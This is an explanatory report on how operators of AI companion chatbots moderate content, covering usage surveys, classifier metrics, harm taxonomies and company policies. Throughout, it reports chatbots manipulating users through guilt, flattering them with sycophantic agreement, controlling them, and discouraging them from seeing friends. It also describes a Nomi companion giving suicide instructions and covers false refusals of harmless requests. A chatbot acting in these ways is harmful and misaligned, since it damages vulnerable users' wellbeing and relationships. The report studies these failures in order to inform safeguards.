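# Content moderation and user safety in AI companion chatbots

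## What companion chatbots are and how moderating them differs from moderating social media

A companion chatbot is an AI product that people talk to for friendship, romance or emotional support. Its operator, the company that runs it, has to decide what the chatbot may say, what users may say to it, and what happens when a conversation turns dangerous. Companies call this work content moderation. The term comes from social media, where it mostly means deciding which users' posts stay up, and it only partly describes what a chatbot operator does.

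### The products and who uses them

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes companions from general assistants such as ChatGPT by their persistent character and continuing relationship with the user. A companion product stores what the user said and brings it up later, while an assistant's session closes after it answers a question. A character is the personality the chatbot plays, written by either the company or a user. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) lists friends, romantic partners and anime figures among the common types of companion and describes them as highly affirming and sycophantic.

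Character.AI was the most widely used companion product among Australian children in a 2026 survey, though only 5% of them had ever tried it. Replika is older, and its owner, Luka of San Francisco, launched it in 2017. According to the directory entry *Replika AI Companion*, it offers adults a continuing conversation with one AI friend over text, voice or video, including unprompted check-in messages. Much of what outsiders know about three smaller products, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, comes from eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. In it, Australia's online safety regulator summarised, but did not test, what these three companies and Character.AI told it about their practices from July to September 2025. Chub AI withdrew from Australia while the regulator was asking its questions. Chai and Chub AI let users switch sexual and other explicit material on or off.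 Nomi users each shape a private companion by writing its backstory, preferences and boundaries, and cannot share the result.

Character.AI's chief executive said in a sworn declaration to a US bankruptcy court in October 2026 that the service had about 12 million monthly active users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it, as reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). The declaration also includes a reference to "tens of millions" of users, which is consistent with the lower figure only if it counts registered or past accounts. It is unclear from the declaration whether the company took these measurements before or after it closed open-ended chat to under-18s, a change that began in October 2025.

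Character.ai is being sold. It announced a bankruptcy filing in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), blaming legal, regulatory and operational pressures. Families had filed several lawsuits saying their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Forty-two state attorneys general then opposed the sale of users' chats, including those of 2.1 million minors, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a buyer called Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running and receive its models and adult users' chat histories, but not under-18 accounts or their data. A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8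 December 2026.

The best recent figures on children come from Australia, where Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 for eSafety in February and early March 2026 for *Talking to machines*. Of these children, 79% had used an AI companion or assistant at some point; 78% had used an assistant and 8% a companion. Only 4% had used a companion in the previous four weeks. At some point, 5% had used Character.AI, 1% or 2% had used Chai (eSafety's two publications differ), and under 1% each had used Chub AI and Nomi.

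That 8% rate varied by group. Among children with a diagnosed mental health condition, 17% had used a companion, against 7% of children without a disability. Among sexually diverse teens the share was 27%, although the sample included only 96 of them. An operator should therefore expect a higher share of vulnerable users than in the general population. The survey drew on volunteers from an online panel, recruited through their parents, and Herbert and colleagues warn that some children may have hidden their companion use. The true figure could be higher or lower than 8%.

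People also have personal conversations with general assistants such as ChatGPT. Its app alone passed one billion monthly users in 2026, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*. Half of the Australian children who had used an assistant had used one for something personal or social, such as getting health advice or talking through a problem. That is roughly 39% of all the children surveyed, about five times the share who had ever opened a companion app. Assistant users leaned towards advice, while companion users leaned towards role-play, flirting and casual chat. But safeguards that apply only to products sold as companions would miss most of the personal conversations these children have with AI.

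### How a reply is produced

Suppose a user starts chatting with a ship's captain, a character written by another user. After the user sends a message, roughly the following happens before the captain's answer appears.

1. The operator's software starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that fixes the model's role, tone and limits. The character description goes in here: the captain is gruff, loyal and hiding a crime.
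2. The software adds the chat history. A language model keeps no record of a conversation from one reply to the next, so the software has to send the earlier messages again every time. When a chat grows too long, it drops or condenses the oldest part. What users experience as the character's memory is often a set of saved notes that the software puts back in.
3. It adds the user's new message.
4. The model, a program trained on a very large amount of text, generates a reply one word or word fragment at a time, choosing among likely continuations. Chance usually plays a part in the choice, so the same input can yield a harmless reply once and a harmful one the next time.
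5. The software shows the reply to the user and stores it in the history.

Each reply becomes part of the input for the next. If the captain threatens the user once and no filter blocks the threat, it stays in the history. Because the model continues text in the style of what came before, it is then more likely to produce another threat.

It is also hard to say who wrote the captain's words. One user wrote the description, another wrote the message, and a third party may have trained the model. About a third of the models that Character.AI used in 2025 were its own; the rest were commercial or community models that others had already adapted. Chub AI reported using only community models. eSafety accepts that an operator may not know what data a third-party model was trained on, but still holds the operator responsible for filtering the model's inputs and outputs.

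### What changes from social media

On a social network, users write the posts and the company hosts them. In a companion chat, the operator's own system writes about half of the conversation, including much of the harmful content. One in five of the Australian children who had used an assistant or companion reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. The most common were the chatbot trying to control them in some way (13%), hateful remarks about groups of people (9%), and harmful advice (6%).

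The operator of a companion chatbot has options that a social network lacks. It can retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt, or replace a reply before anyone reads it. Removing a model's sentence doesn't take away anyone's right to speak, so the free-expression objection to removing posts has less force here. It still has some force because the deleted sentence may be part of a story the user is halfway through.

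The chat is also private, whereas social networks rely heavily on people who come across a post and report it. Even a private message on those networks has a recipient who can complain. In a companion chat, the only person present is the user, who may want the content, be in distress, or not know that reporting is possible. In the survey by Herbert and colleagues, 11% of children said that every tool they had used offered a way to report, and 52% were unsure. Parents are a weak substitute, since only 43% of those whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85% for assistants.

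Report counts are low, as one would expect. Over three months in 2025, Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm material worldwide, Chai 28 and Nomi 2. Character.AI claimed 12 million monthly users a year later, which would make 642 about one report for every 19,000 users. The dates don't match, so this ratio is only an order of magnitude, but self-harm probably came up more often than that. Chub AI's 47 confirmed reports about child sexual exploitation and abuse material (CSEA) all came from trusted flaggers, outside experts whom platforms rely on to spot it. An operator that waits for complaints will miss most problems, so automatic checking is the main way to find them.

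Automated moderation cannot easily distinguish fiction from sincere statements. A captain's threat that the user will not leave the ship alive is part of an adventure story, but a user who types that they do not want to live any more may be writing a character's line or speaking for themselves, in the same words. Chai told eSafety that for this reason it avoids sentiment analysis, which scores text as positive, negative or neutral, calling it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". Instead, it tries to classify what the user wants from the conversation. eSafety replies that suitably trained language models can identify context and intent, and can detect when a conversation begins to shift towards self-harm. Chai has a point about crude sentiment scores, since a good tragedy is negative throughout, but a classifier of intent still has to detect when users are talking about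 themselves through the story.

Finally, harm can build up over many turns. A social media moderator can usually judge a post on its own. A companion's remark that the user's friends do not really understand them is unremarkable once, but it can be harmful when repeated nightly for two months to a fourteen-year-old who has stopped seeing those friends, even though no single message in the log would look like a violation. This can happen through the chat history, which feeds each reply into the next, or through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected data. Chai, Character.AI and Nomi all told eSafety that they used individual and collective chat histories to adjust their models. eSafety notes that this can make replies more personal and can also lead a user down a harmful path. How often it does so is unknown, because the survey asked children whether something had ever happened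 and not how it developed.

### Messages, replies, characters and accounts

An operator can step in at four places, and the companies that answered eSafety used them in different combinations.

User messages give the earliest sign that something is wrong with the user or the request. When Chai's system flags a message, a different model takes over and replies that the message is inappropriate. The operator can also stop its own system by moderating the chatbot's replies. Character.AI filters some replies and shows the user a pop-up reminding them of the rules.

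Characters have no close equivalent on social media. One badly designed character can produce the same harm in thousands of separate chats, so removing the character does more than blocking its replies one at a time. Shared characters are also the only part of a companion service that strangers can see and report. Chai's public feed and default search exclude characters that its system flags as unsuitable for children. Nomi blocks certain keywords in character descriptions to prevent users from creating characters that appear to be minors.

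An account links a person's activity across many chats, and acting against it is the most severe form of moderation. Services varied widely in how they did this. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate CSEA, which eSafety considers an inadequate response to unlawful material. Character.AI banned or suspended users when it detected new CSEA in a model's reply, but not when it detected new CSEA in the user's own message.

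### Measuring whether a filter works

Most automatic checks rely on a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a category such as self-harm. The operator picks a threshold, and the system acts on every text that scores above it.

The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 user messages express a real intention to self-harm. The base rate, the share of checked items that are harmful, is then 0.1%.

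| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged (of 100) | 80 | 50 |
| Harmless messages flagged (of 99,900) | 999 | 100 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | 7% | 33% |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. A false positive is a harmless message that gets flagged. At the lower threshold, the classifier flags just 1% of harmless messages, but there are so many harmless messages that false positives outnumber real cases by twelve to one. Raising the threshold removes most of the false positives, but the classifier then misses thirty more people.

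Precision depends on the base rate, the share of messages that are harmful, as well as on the classifier. If 1,000 of the 100,000 messages were harmful instead of 100, the same classifier at the lower threshold would reach a precision of about 45%. An operator can therefore learn very little about precision in live chats from a vendor's figure measured on a test set in which half the messages are harmful.

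Overall error rate, the percentage of all decisions that are wrong, is an even less useful guide. In the example, the lower threshold gives an error rate of about 1%, while a filter that never flags anything gets only the 100 harmful messages wrong, for an error rate of 0.1%. eSafety nonetheless asked the four companies for error rates, along with a confidence score for each tool. Chub AI had neither. Nomi said that it no longer recorded them for some tools and did not know them for others, and Chai described its error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said that its methods did not translate into those metrics and that it measured precision and recall, among other things. Measuring precision and recall is better practice, but eSafety published no values, so outsiders cannot tell how well the filters performed. Even published values would mean little without the written policy defining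 which messages are harmful, because that definition determines which messages count as missed.

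## Deciding what to forbid, allow and flag

A filter's precision and recall depend on what its operator has decided to call harmful. "No self-harm content" is enough for terms of service, but people labelling real chats will soon find cases it doesn't settle. The rule might cover a user who writes that they wanted to die last year, or a soldier who takes his own life in a war story, or it might cover only a chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm.

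### From a written rule to a label

Turning a rule into labels usually takes several rounds. Someone defines the category and adds examples that fall just inside and just outside it. Annotators use the definition to label real chats, and the cases they disagree about go back to whoever wrote the policy. The operator can then train a classifier on the finished labels. It can also give the written definitions to a guard model, a language model that labels messages or replies as safe or unsafe under a policy.

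A definition of self-harm material has to specify whose conduct it covers. eSafety defines it as material that encourages, promotes or gives instruction in suicide, self-injury or disordered eating. A user who says they feel suicidal does none of these, so an operator that used this definition to filter user messages would miss the people it most needs to reach. The operator needs one label for encouragement, which it blocks in the chatbot's replies, and another for disclosure, which it answers with help.

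*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026), a set of 2,123 labelled Replika conversations, counts an exchange as unsafe if the chatbot brings up an inappropriate or harmful topic, or if the user brings up an inappropriate one and the chatbot follows, reinforces or escalates it. A grim message from a user is therefore not a violation by itself. Annotators still have to decide what counts as inappropriate.

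Narrower questions leave less to the annotator's judgement. In *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 broke 13 broad categories into 135 test points, each describing one concrete behaviour, and the researchers reviewed them all by hand. A test point for manipulation might be that the character makes the user feel guilty for ending the chat. Two people are more likely to agree on whether a character did this than on whether a reply is "manipulative".

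### Thirteen categories from shared Replika chats

Both projects took their categories from *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Zhang and Li's team downloaded public posts made on a Reddit forum for Replika users from March 2017 to March 2023. Many posts contained screenshots of chats, which gave the researchers 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 people.

Two researchers independently coded 400 entries using existing lists of AI harms, which included financial loss and loss of agency. Their results differed noticeably, and the lists had no categories for manipulation, sexual harassment or infidelity. The team then labelled what the chatbot did instead of the damage that followed, and borrowed categories such as disregard and infidelity from research on human relationships. This produced 12 categories, and another round of coding added a thirteenth.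 Labelling behaviour is the practical choice for an operator, because its filter has access to the chatbot's replies but not to their effects on the user.

| Category | What the chatbot does | Share of harmful instances |
|---|---|---|
| **General content harms** | | |
| Misinformation | Makes false claims about the world or about itself | 18.7% |
| Sexual misconduct | Persists with unwanted advances, or has sexual chats involving a minor | 16.3% |
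| Antisocial behaviour | Acts out, encourages or makes light of crime or mass violence | 10% |
| Physical aggression | Acts out, encourages or makes light of physical violence | 8% |
| Verbal abuse | Insults or humiliates the user or others | 6.4% |
| Substance abuse | Acts out, encourages or makes light of drug or alcohol abuse | 4.5% |
| Privacy violations | Breaches the user's privacy, or implies that it has | 4.1% |
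| Biased opinion | Repeats stereotypes or prejudice | 3% |
| Self-harm and suicide | Supports, worsens or glamorises self-harm | 2.9% |
| **Relational harms** | | |
| Disregard | Dismisses the user's feelings or needs | 13.2% |
| Control | Coerces the user or asserts dominance | 6.2% |
| Manipulation | Uses guilt, deception or sales pressure to steer the user | 3.5% |
| Infidelity | Implies a romantic or sexual attachment to someone else | 3% |

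An operator could take most of the general categories from a social media policy, but the four relational categories, about a quarter of the total, depend on the chatbot's role as a friend or partner. One user was furious when Replika changed the subject after they mentioned their bullied daughter, whereas a search engine that did this would merely be useless. Zhang and colleagues call these four behaviours relational transgressions and use "relational harm" for the damage that may follow to the user's relationships with other people or their ability to form them. They could not tell from their data how often that damage occurred. A policy has to define relational harm as the behaviour, because operators can label only the behaviour.

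The percentages describe only the chats that forum members chose to post. People share chats that are funny, shocking or moving, so an operator cannot use the table to estimate how often Replika misbehaved, let alone how often a different product on a newer model would.

The list also has gaps. It covers only the chatbot's conduct, so an operator needs separate rules for what users ask for. It has no separate category for child sexual exploitation and abuse, and it gives sexual chat with a minor the same label as a chatbot's unwanted flirting with an adult. US operators must by law report child sexual abuse material, so they would have to split that label before using it.

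### The contested choices

Where sexual role-play between an adult and a chatbot is lawful, the case for allowing it is that no second person can be hurt and many users want it. The taxonomy's sexual misconduct category covers advances the user has refused, sexual chat involving minors, and replies that make light of unethical practices, so it leaves room for erotica that an adult wants. Ren and colleagues refer readers to the same definitions but call the category "sexual behavior", and it makes up about 48% of their dataset. An operator that trained a filter on the label's name alone could ban all sexual content.

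The case against allowing erotica is that operators have struggled to limit it to users who want it. Zhang and colleagues found complaints that Replika continued making advances after users had said no. Some of these users thought of it as a friend, and some were underage. Age checks have also been weak. In eSafety's survey, 2% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used a companion app meant for adults. Replika's owner removed erotic role-play in early 2023 and restored it for some users a month later. A reasonable compromise is to leave sexual content off until a verified adult turns it on, and to treat any refusal during a scene as final. Turning it on shows only a general preference, so the filter still has to detect refusals.

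**Dark fiction.** The taxonomy's definitions of violence and crime include acts that the chatbot only simulates. Read literally, they would forbid a heist story. Writers and players have good reason to object, since murder and cruelty are ordinary material for fiction. Some Replika users armed their companion with imaginary weapons to see what it would do. But fiction can still harm the user. In one role-play that Zhang and colleagues describe, a user wrote that they had fallen to the ground, and Replika responded by killing them and violating the body, which clearly shocked the user.

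Who introduced the violence is a better guide to what to allow than how violent the text is, because a user who asks for a massacre has chosen to read about one, unlike a user whose chatbot adds it unprompted. Working instructions for hurting someone need a stricter rule, because they are just as usable when a fictional character explains them.

**Jealousy and infidelity.** One user complained that their Replika had cheated on them "and she liked it". Whether the chatbot did anything wrong depends on what the user wanted. Someone writing a melodrama may ask for an unfaithful lover, and a partner who never feels jealous can make the fiction dull. For someone who treats the companion as a real partner, the same behavior can be a betrayal. Ren and colleagues left infidelity and disregard out of their eight harm categories, while Liao and colleagues kept both.

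A character's jealousy is more worrying when it concerns the user's real life. Zhang and colleagues classify jealousy about a user's human relationships as manipulation when the chatbot uses it to make the user feel guilty. They also describe Replika telling a user to leave work early to spend more time with it. An operator could allow a character to envy a fictional rival but forbid it to discourage the user from seeing friends, going to work or closing the app. That rule is easier to apply than a general ban on jealous characters, although a filter must still distinguish real friends from fictional ones.

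**Comforting agreement.** People come to a companion chatbot partly because it does not judge them, which makes it easy for the chatbot to tell them they are right when they are wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this algorithmic conformity and found that Replika agreed with users' insults about themselves and with praise for Nazis. None of the 13 categories is specifically for this behavior. Misinformation covers the chatbot's own false statements, but a reply such as "yes, they all secretly hate you" endorses the user's guess about their own life, which an annotator cannot check.

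Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that chatbots' tendency to validate can strengthen suicidal thinking and turn impulses into action, and concludes that suicidal patients should not use them. Gentler comfort may also do harm. In Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), the mother of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide, says her daughter would probably have confided in people if she had not had the chatbot. Nobody can test that belief, but it points to a harm that a rule about individual replies would miss, because a chatbot could keep someone from confiding in people even if each reply were kind and sensible.

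Contradicting users also causes problems, because the chatbot knows only what they have told it, and a user who wanted sympathy may feel dismissed, which is a form of disregard in the taxonomy. One workable rule is to let the chatbot accept the user's feeling without endorsing their claim or plan. For example, it can say that being left out hurts without confirming that the user's friends excluded them on purpose.

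**Autonomy and protection.** These disputes reflect a disagreement about whom the rules are for. Strict rules for everyone protect people in crisis but restrict all other adults as if they were in crisis too, while loose rules preserve most users' autonomy but leave vulnerable users to protect themselves. Different settings for different users help, but the operator has to learn more about everyone's age or mental health to identify who is vulnerable.

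Respect for autonomy is a strong reason to let adults have the erotica and dark fiction they choose, and it is also a reason to forbid manipulation, which interferes with people's choices. An operator that defends its product by appealing to adult freedom should therefore be stricter about guilt-tripping and sales pressure than about sexual content.

### What the companies wrote down

All four companies that eSafety questioned agreed that CSEA and self-harm material were unlawful or harmful, and that children should not have unrestricted access to pornography. Their terms of service in late 2025 did not always reflect these views. Nomi's terms referred to unlawful and pornographic material but did not specifically prohibit using the service to generate CSEA or instructions for suicide. Chub AI's prohibited CSEA but did not specifically prohibit encouraging suicide, and did not mention pornography.

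Chub AI's terms had no rule on self-harm, and the company did not look for self-harm in users' messages or act on it. eSafety asked each company for confirmed reports of content that broke its own terms, so Chub AI had no count for self-harm, and a missing count like this can make a service's record look clean.

The services differed more openly on sexual content. Character.AI filtered it for everyone, more heavily for under-18s, and confirmed 3,164 user reports about pornography in three months. Chai let users turn on explicit material, yet confirmed 504 such reports as breaches of its terms. Chai must therefore forbid some sexual content, but eSafety's findings do not show which kinds.

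The companies have since changed some of this. Chai began redirecting some harmful prompts as users sent them, and stopped offering free access in Australia in March 2026. Character.AI's Community Guidelines of May 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Automated Moderation and Human Review Disclosure*, state that software and human reviewers filter "illegal or harmful content", a phrase too broad to show users what is forbidden.

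#### Meta's internal standards

The longest set of rules to become public came from Meta, whose chatbots run on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In August 2025 Reuters described a leaked document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to the story as carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*.

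The standards gave examples of acceptable and unacceptable outputs. They allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child and to praise a shirtless eight-year-old's body, but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. They banned hate speech, with an exception that let a chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. They also allowed false stories about public figures if the stories carried a disclaimer that they were untrue.

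Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman said that the examples involving children were errors that contradicted the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them. But a contractor deciding whether to approve a reply will look for the closest example, and so will follow the examples even where they contradict the policies. The spokesman also said that Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about, and the company declined to share the new version.

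Meta then tightened its rules for young users in stages. It first stopped its chatbots from having romantic conversations with teenagers or discussing self-harm with them, as The Decoder (2025) reported. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* describes later guidelines for contractors, which barred romantic role-play whenever the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. The guidelines still allowed chatbots to discuss abuse as long as the conversation did not enable or encourage it, which matters to teenagers who are trying to tell someone they were abused.

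In October 2025, Mosseri and Wang (2025) promised in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to switch off one-to-one chats with characters, and described a content standard for teenagers "inspired by" film ratings for ages 13 and over. In January 2026, before those parental controls had arrived, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its characters worldwide until a new version was ready. In April it added a note that the US film industry's ratings body had not worked on or endorsed Meta's settings. Film ratings are familiar to parents, but they are given to finished films, and a chatbot writes something new for every user.

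By August 2026, Meta was no longer deciding this question alone. New Mexico's attorney general said that his state had won a direct ban in court on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. He regretted that Meta's settlement with 51 other attorneys general lacked one (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had the opposite concern, warning that the settlement could bring intrusive age checks for all users and limits on children "regardless of their individual needs".

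#### Nomi and the charge of censorship

A companion on Nomi discussed suicide explicitly with a user named Nowatzki and gave him instructions. Futurism recounts that he asked Glimpse AI, which runs Nomi, to consider showing a suicide hotline notice when chats became troubling. The company objected to "censoring" its AI, according to the MIT Technology Review headline in USC Viterbi's *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (2025). Its chief executive did not answer the magazine's questions about what guardrails Nomi had or whether it allowed its companions to discuss suicide, according to the reprint in ISPR's *Company creates AI chatbot that encourages suicide* (2025).

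The company has a serious argument on its side. Nomi's users praised its unfiltered conversations as better than its competitors'. People in distress may also value being able to say something frightening without the conversation shutting down. Zhang and colleagues note that users often find ready-made crisis responses scripted and inauthentic. An operator that answers every mention of death with the same paragraph could discourage users from bringing it up.

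But Nowatzki had asked the company to add a notice, which would remove nothing from the conversation. Replika, a direct competitor, sends a hotline link to users who seem suicidal, according to 404 Media. An objection to clumsy filters also doesn't justify giving a suicidal person instructions. Raffaele Ciriello, who studies AI companions, tested Nomi after an anonymous tip. He reports in *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* that the chatbot gave graphic instructions for all three and escalated the most extreme requests. He calls for enforceable standards.

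"Censorship" is also a poor description here, since Glimpse AI would be restraining its own product. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, made the same distinction between a company letting a user post troubling material and producing it itself when she commented on Meta's standards.

The company has since moved closer to its critics' position. It told eSafety that, some time after September 2025, it added a hidden instruction for every companion to reject CSEA and the encouragement of self-harm. The instruction still allows conversations about suicide, so the company has kept most of what it had been defending.

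### Who gets to decide

In a small company, the founders' preferences can become the policy with little to check them. Nomi had seven staff in 2025, none of whom worked only on safety. At Meta, lawyers, engineers and an ethicist approved rules that the company disowned once the public saw them. Adding reviewers does not guarantee better rules if they all work for the company. The programmer Willison (2025) called documents like Meta's some of the best evidence of how chatbots can be expected to behave, and wished that companies were more open about such decisions. Publishing the rules would let outsiders object before they leaked to a reporter, although detailed rules might also help people evade the filters.

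Clinicians can tell an operator which replies are dangerous to someone in crisis, but they are less suited to deciding how much risk an adult may accept for the sake of a story. Character.AI said it worked with child safety experts on its under-18 service, but eSafety's account does not show which rules the experts changed.

App stores and payment companies can push a service towards a stricter policy without considering any particular conversation. An app store's age rating affects who can download a companion app, and an operator that sells sexual content has to meet the card networks' rules for adult businesses.

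Legislators and law officers mostly act after something has gone wrong. US Senator Hawley ordered Meta to preserve its records for Congress (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025), and Senator Markey urged the company to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. A coalition of attorneys general has also pressed the industry about sycophantic and delusional outputs, according to the Illinois Attorney General. Sexual chat with a child is much easier to prohibit by law than excessive agreement, because almost nobody defends it and the violation is visible in the text.

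National rules can also change what a service offers without changing what its operator thinks is acceptable. Chub AI told eSafety that it blocked explicit companions in Australia from July 2025. Australian users who searched for some of them saw a message that said the law restricted the content and suggested using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

Users have the least formal influence, although the taxonomy could not exist without the chats they posted. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving them more influence through ratings and structured reports. This would help with disregard and infidelity, where the user's expectations largely determine whether anything went wrong, but less with flattery or manipulation that the user enjoys.

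### What disagreement between annotators shows

Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each call 10% of messages harmful and agree on 90% of all messages. If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 82%, since both would have called most messages harmless (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is therefore only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

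After Zhang and colleagues rewrote their categories, agreement between their two human coders, measured by kappa, was above 0.67 for every category, which the researchers considered acceptable. GPT-4o, the language model that labelled most of the dataset, had a kappa of 0.66 against the human labels. But the model also found harm more often, which kappa does not show. The human coders found harm in 454 of 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts (23%), while the model found it in about 30% of the rest. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The model seems to have applied the same definitions more broadly, which on a live service would mean almost a third more flags under the same policy.

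Ren and colleagues compared one human annotator's labels with the most common answer from 20 language models and got a kappa of 0.59. They had chosen many conversations on which an earlier group of models was split, so agreement on ordinary chats would probably be higher. The annotator then revised the labels after seeing the models' answers. This may have corrected some mistakes, but it also moved the labels closer to the answers of the models the researchers later tested against them.

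Liao and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.95 between their best AI judge and human annotators, but the judge had a much easier task. It only had to decide whether a chatbot had shown one specified behaviour in a conversation built to provoke it, while Ren's annotator had to choose among nine labels for a real and often ambiguous chat. Much of the difference may therefore come from the difficulty of the task rather than the skill of the judge or annotator.

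Some disagreement between annotators comes from carelessness, which better training will reduce, and some comes from vague wording, which the policy's author can fix. The rest reflects different values. Two annotators may interpret a chatbot's jealous message the same way and still disagree about whether an adult should be able to receive it. A majority vote hides this dispute, and a classifier trained on the resulting label will enforce the majority's view on everyone. Operators would do better to record split votes and have someone with authority over the policy decide them openly.

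### One reply under three policies

Suppose a user has created a chatbot character who is a jealous romantic partner, and tells it that they are going to a friend's birthday party. The chatbot replies, "Go, then. None of them know you the way I do, and I'll be miserable until you come back."

A policy built around adult fiction allows the reply because it treats the user's autonomy as decisive. The user asked for a jealous character and has not objected, and nothing in the reply is illegal.

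A policy based on the four relational categories flags the line as manipulation because the character uses guilt to influence a decision outside the story. The deciding reason is to protect the user's other relationships. The operator might replace the line with one in which the character is envious but tells the user to have a good time.

If the user is 15, an operator with a policy for minors like Meta's revised guidelines blocks the jealous reply because the policy forbids any romantic role-play with a child. It would block a generous, affectionate reply for the same reason.

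To apply these policies, a filter would need information that isn't in the reply: how the user described the character, whether the party is real, and how old the user is.

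## Building the filters between user and chatbot

Suppose the user in the last example goes to the party, comes home early and writes to their jealous chatbot partner, "I don't think I can do this any more." The user may mean going to parties, staying in the relationship or staying alive. An operator can affect what happens next at many points, from the training data to the finished reply, with different information available at each.

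### Before the user types anything

The earliest check removes harmful text from the data that the model learns from. Character.AI and Chai told eSafety that they ran classifiers over the training data for their own text models. This adds no delay to a chat, but a model can still combine harmless material into something harmful. eSafety warns that a model trained on ordinary images of children and on adult pornography may still be able to generate CSEA. Operators that use other companies' models can filter only the data they add. Chub AI had fine-tuned 56% of its community models, but it checked the added data for new CSEA in only 11% of those and for self-harm material in none.

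The operator can then fine-tune the model on examples of good replies. In a 2023 blog post, *Creating a safe Replika experience*, Replika said its team had prepared several hundred sample answers on subjects such as racism, abuse and violence. These were meant to teach the chatbot to object to hateful remarks but keep talking. The company said this worked reasonably well in short exchanges. Training on user votes had the opposite effect, because users upvoted replies that agreed with them and the model learned to agree too much.

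Training a model to stay in character may also weaken its original safety training. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, put 5,000 deliberately provocative questions to characters on 16 platforms. The characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of them on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. The researchers suspect that tuning for role-play is partly responsible, but their test cannot isolate its effect because the platforms also had their own instructions, characters and filters.

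Too much safety training causes a different problem, false refusals, in which a chatbot turns down a harmless request. A false refusal would be a poor answer to someone who has just said they can't do this any more. Meta's engineers tracked false refusals through 15 versions of the model behind the company's social characters, as Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel*. On internal test chats, the rate rose above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions and was still around 20% in the last. On real users' chats, it fell from over 20% to under 5%.

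Nomi relied heavily on the model itself, telling eSafety that a properly trained language model learns to detect distress and responds better than a separate tool would. This argument has some merit, because the model already has access to the recent conversation, while many filters receive only one message. But if the model misreads the user's message as a complaint about parties, there is no separate check to catch the mistake. Suppliers don't provide such a check for every product either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them to refuse requests that sexualise minors and monitors its services for abuse, but tells developers that they are best placed to deal with the risks of their own product.

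#### Screening characters

On a service with shared characters, the operator can also check a character before anyone talks to it. The cheapest method is to search its name and description for banned words. In 2024 Character.AI used both industry-standard lists and its own, and said it would add recently removed characters to its own lists, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on Character.AI, confirmed that a keyword filter stopped people from entering slurs and profanity when they created a character, but still found a character described as a paedophile.

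A description is also a poor guide to how a character will behave. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) explains how Chai's earlier system tested behaviour directly. The company ran thousands of logged conversations through each new character, sampled its replies and scored them with a classifier. Chai discarded any character whose scores suggested it was unsafe. This is expensive, but the operator pays once per character instead of once per message. The main weakness is that the test conversations came from other chats, so the test could easily miss a character whose jealousy grows over weeks with one user.

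Lu and colleagues measured the success of Chai's whole safety effort by the share of words in users' conversations that appeared in a dictionary of unsafe terms. The share fell after major updates, which is some evidence that chats became less explicit. But a character can make someone feel guilty about seeing friends without using any of those terms.

Meta rechecks characters whenever their creators change them, which prevents someone from getting a harmless character approved and then rewriting it. Nie and colleagues call the design "fail-closed", meaning that the system rejects any new character that fails a required rule and sends unclear cases to human reviewers. Operators need a similar default for live chats, because a classifier will sometimes crash or take too long. They can then show the unchecked reply or withhold it. Withholding it is safer, but it means a brief fault interrupts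 everyone.

Some platforms have hundreds of thousands of characters, so an operator may also have to choose which to test first. Wei and colleagues trained a model to pick out the less safe characters from features such as occupation, personality and relationship to the user. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of 1. They also found that popular characters gave more unsafe answers than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, although the difference was statistically significant on only eight. Testing the most popular characters first therefore makes sense, and it protects the most users per test, but the operator may lose some of its biggest attractions as a result.

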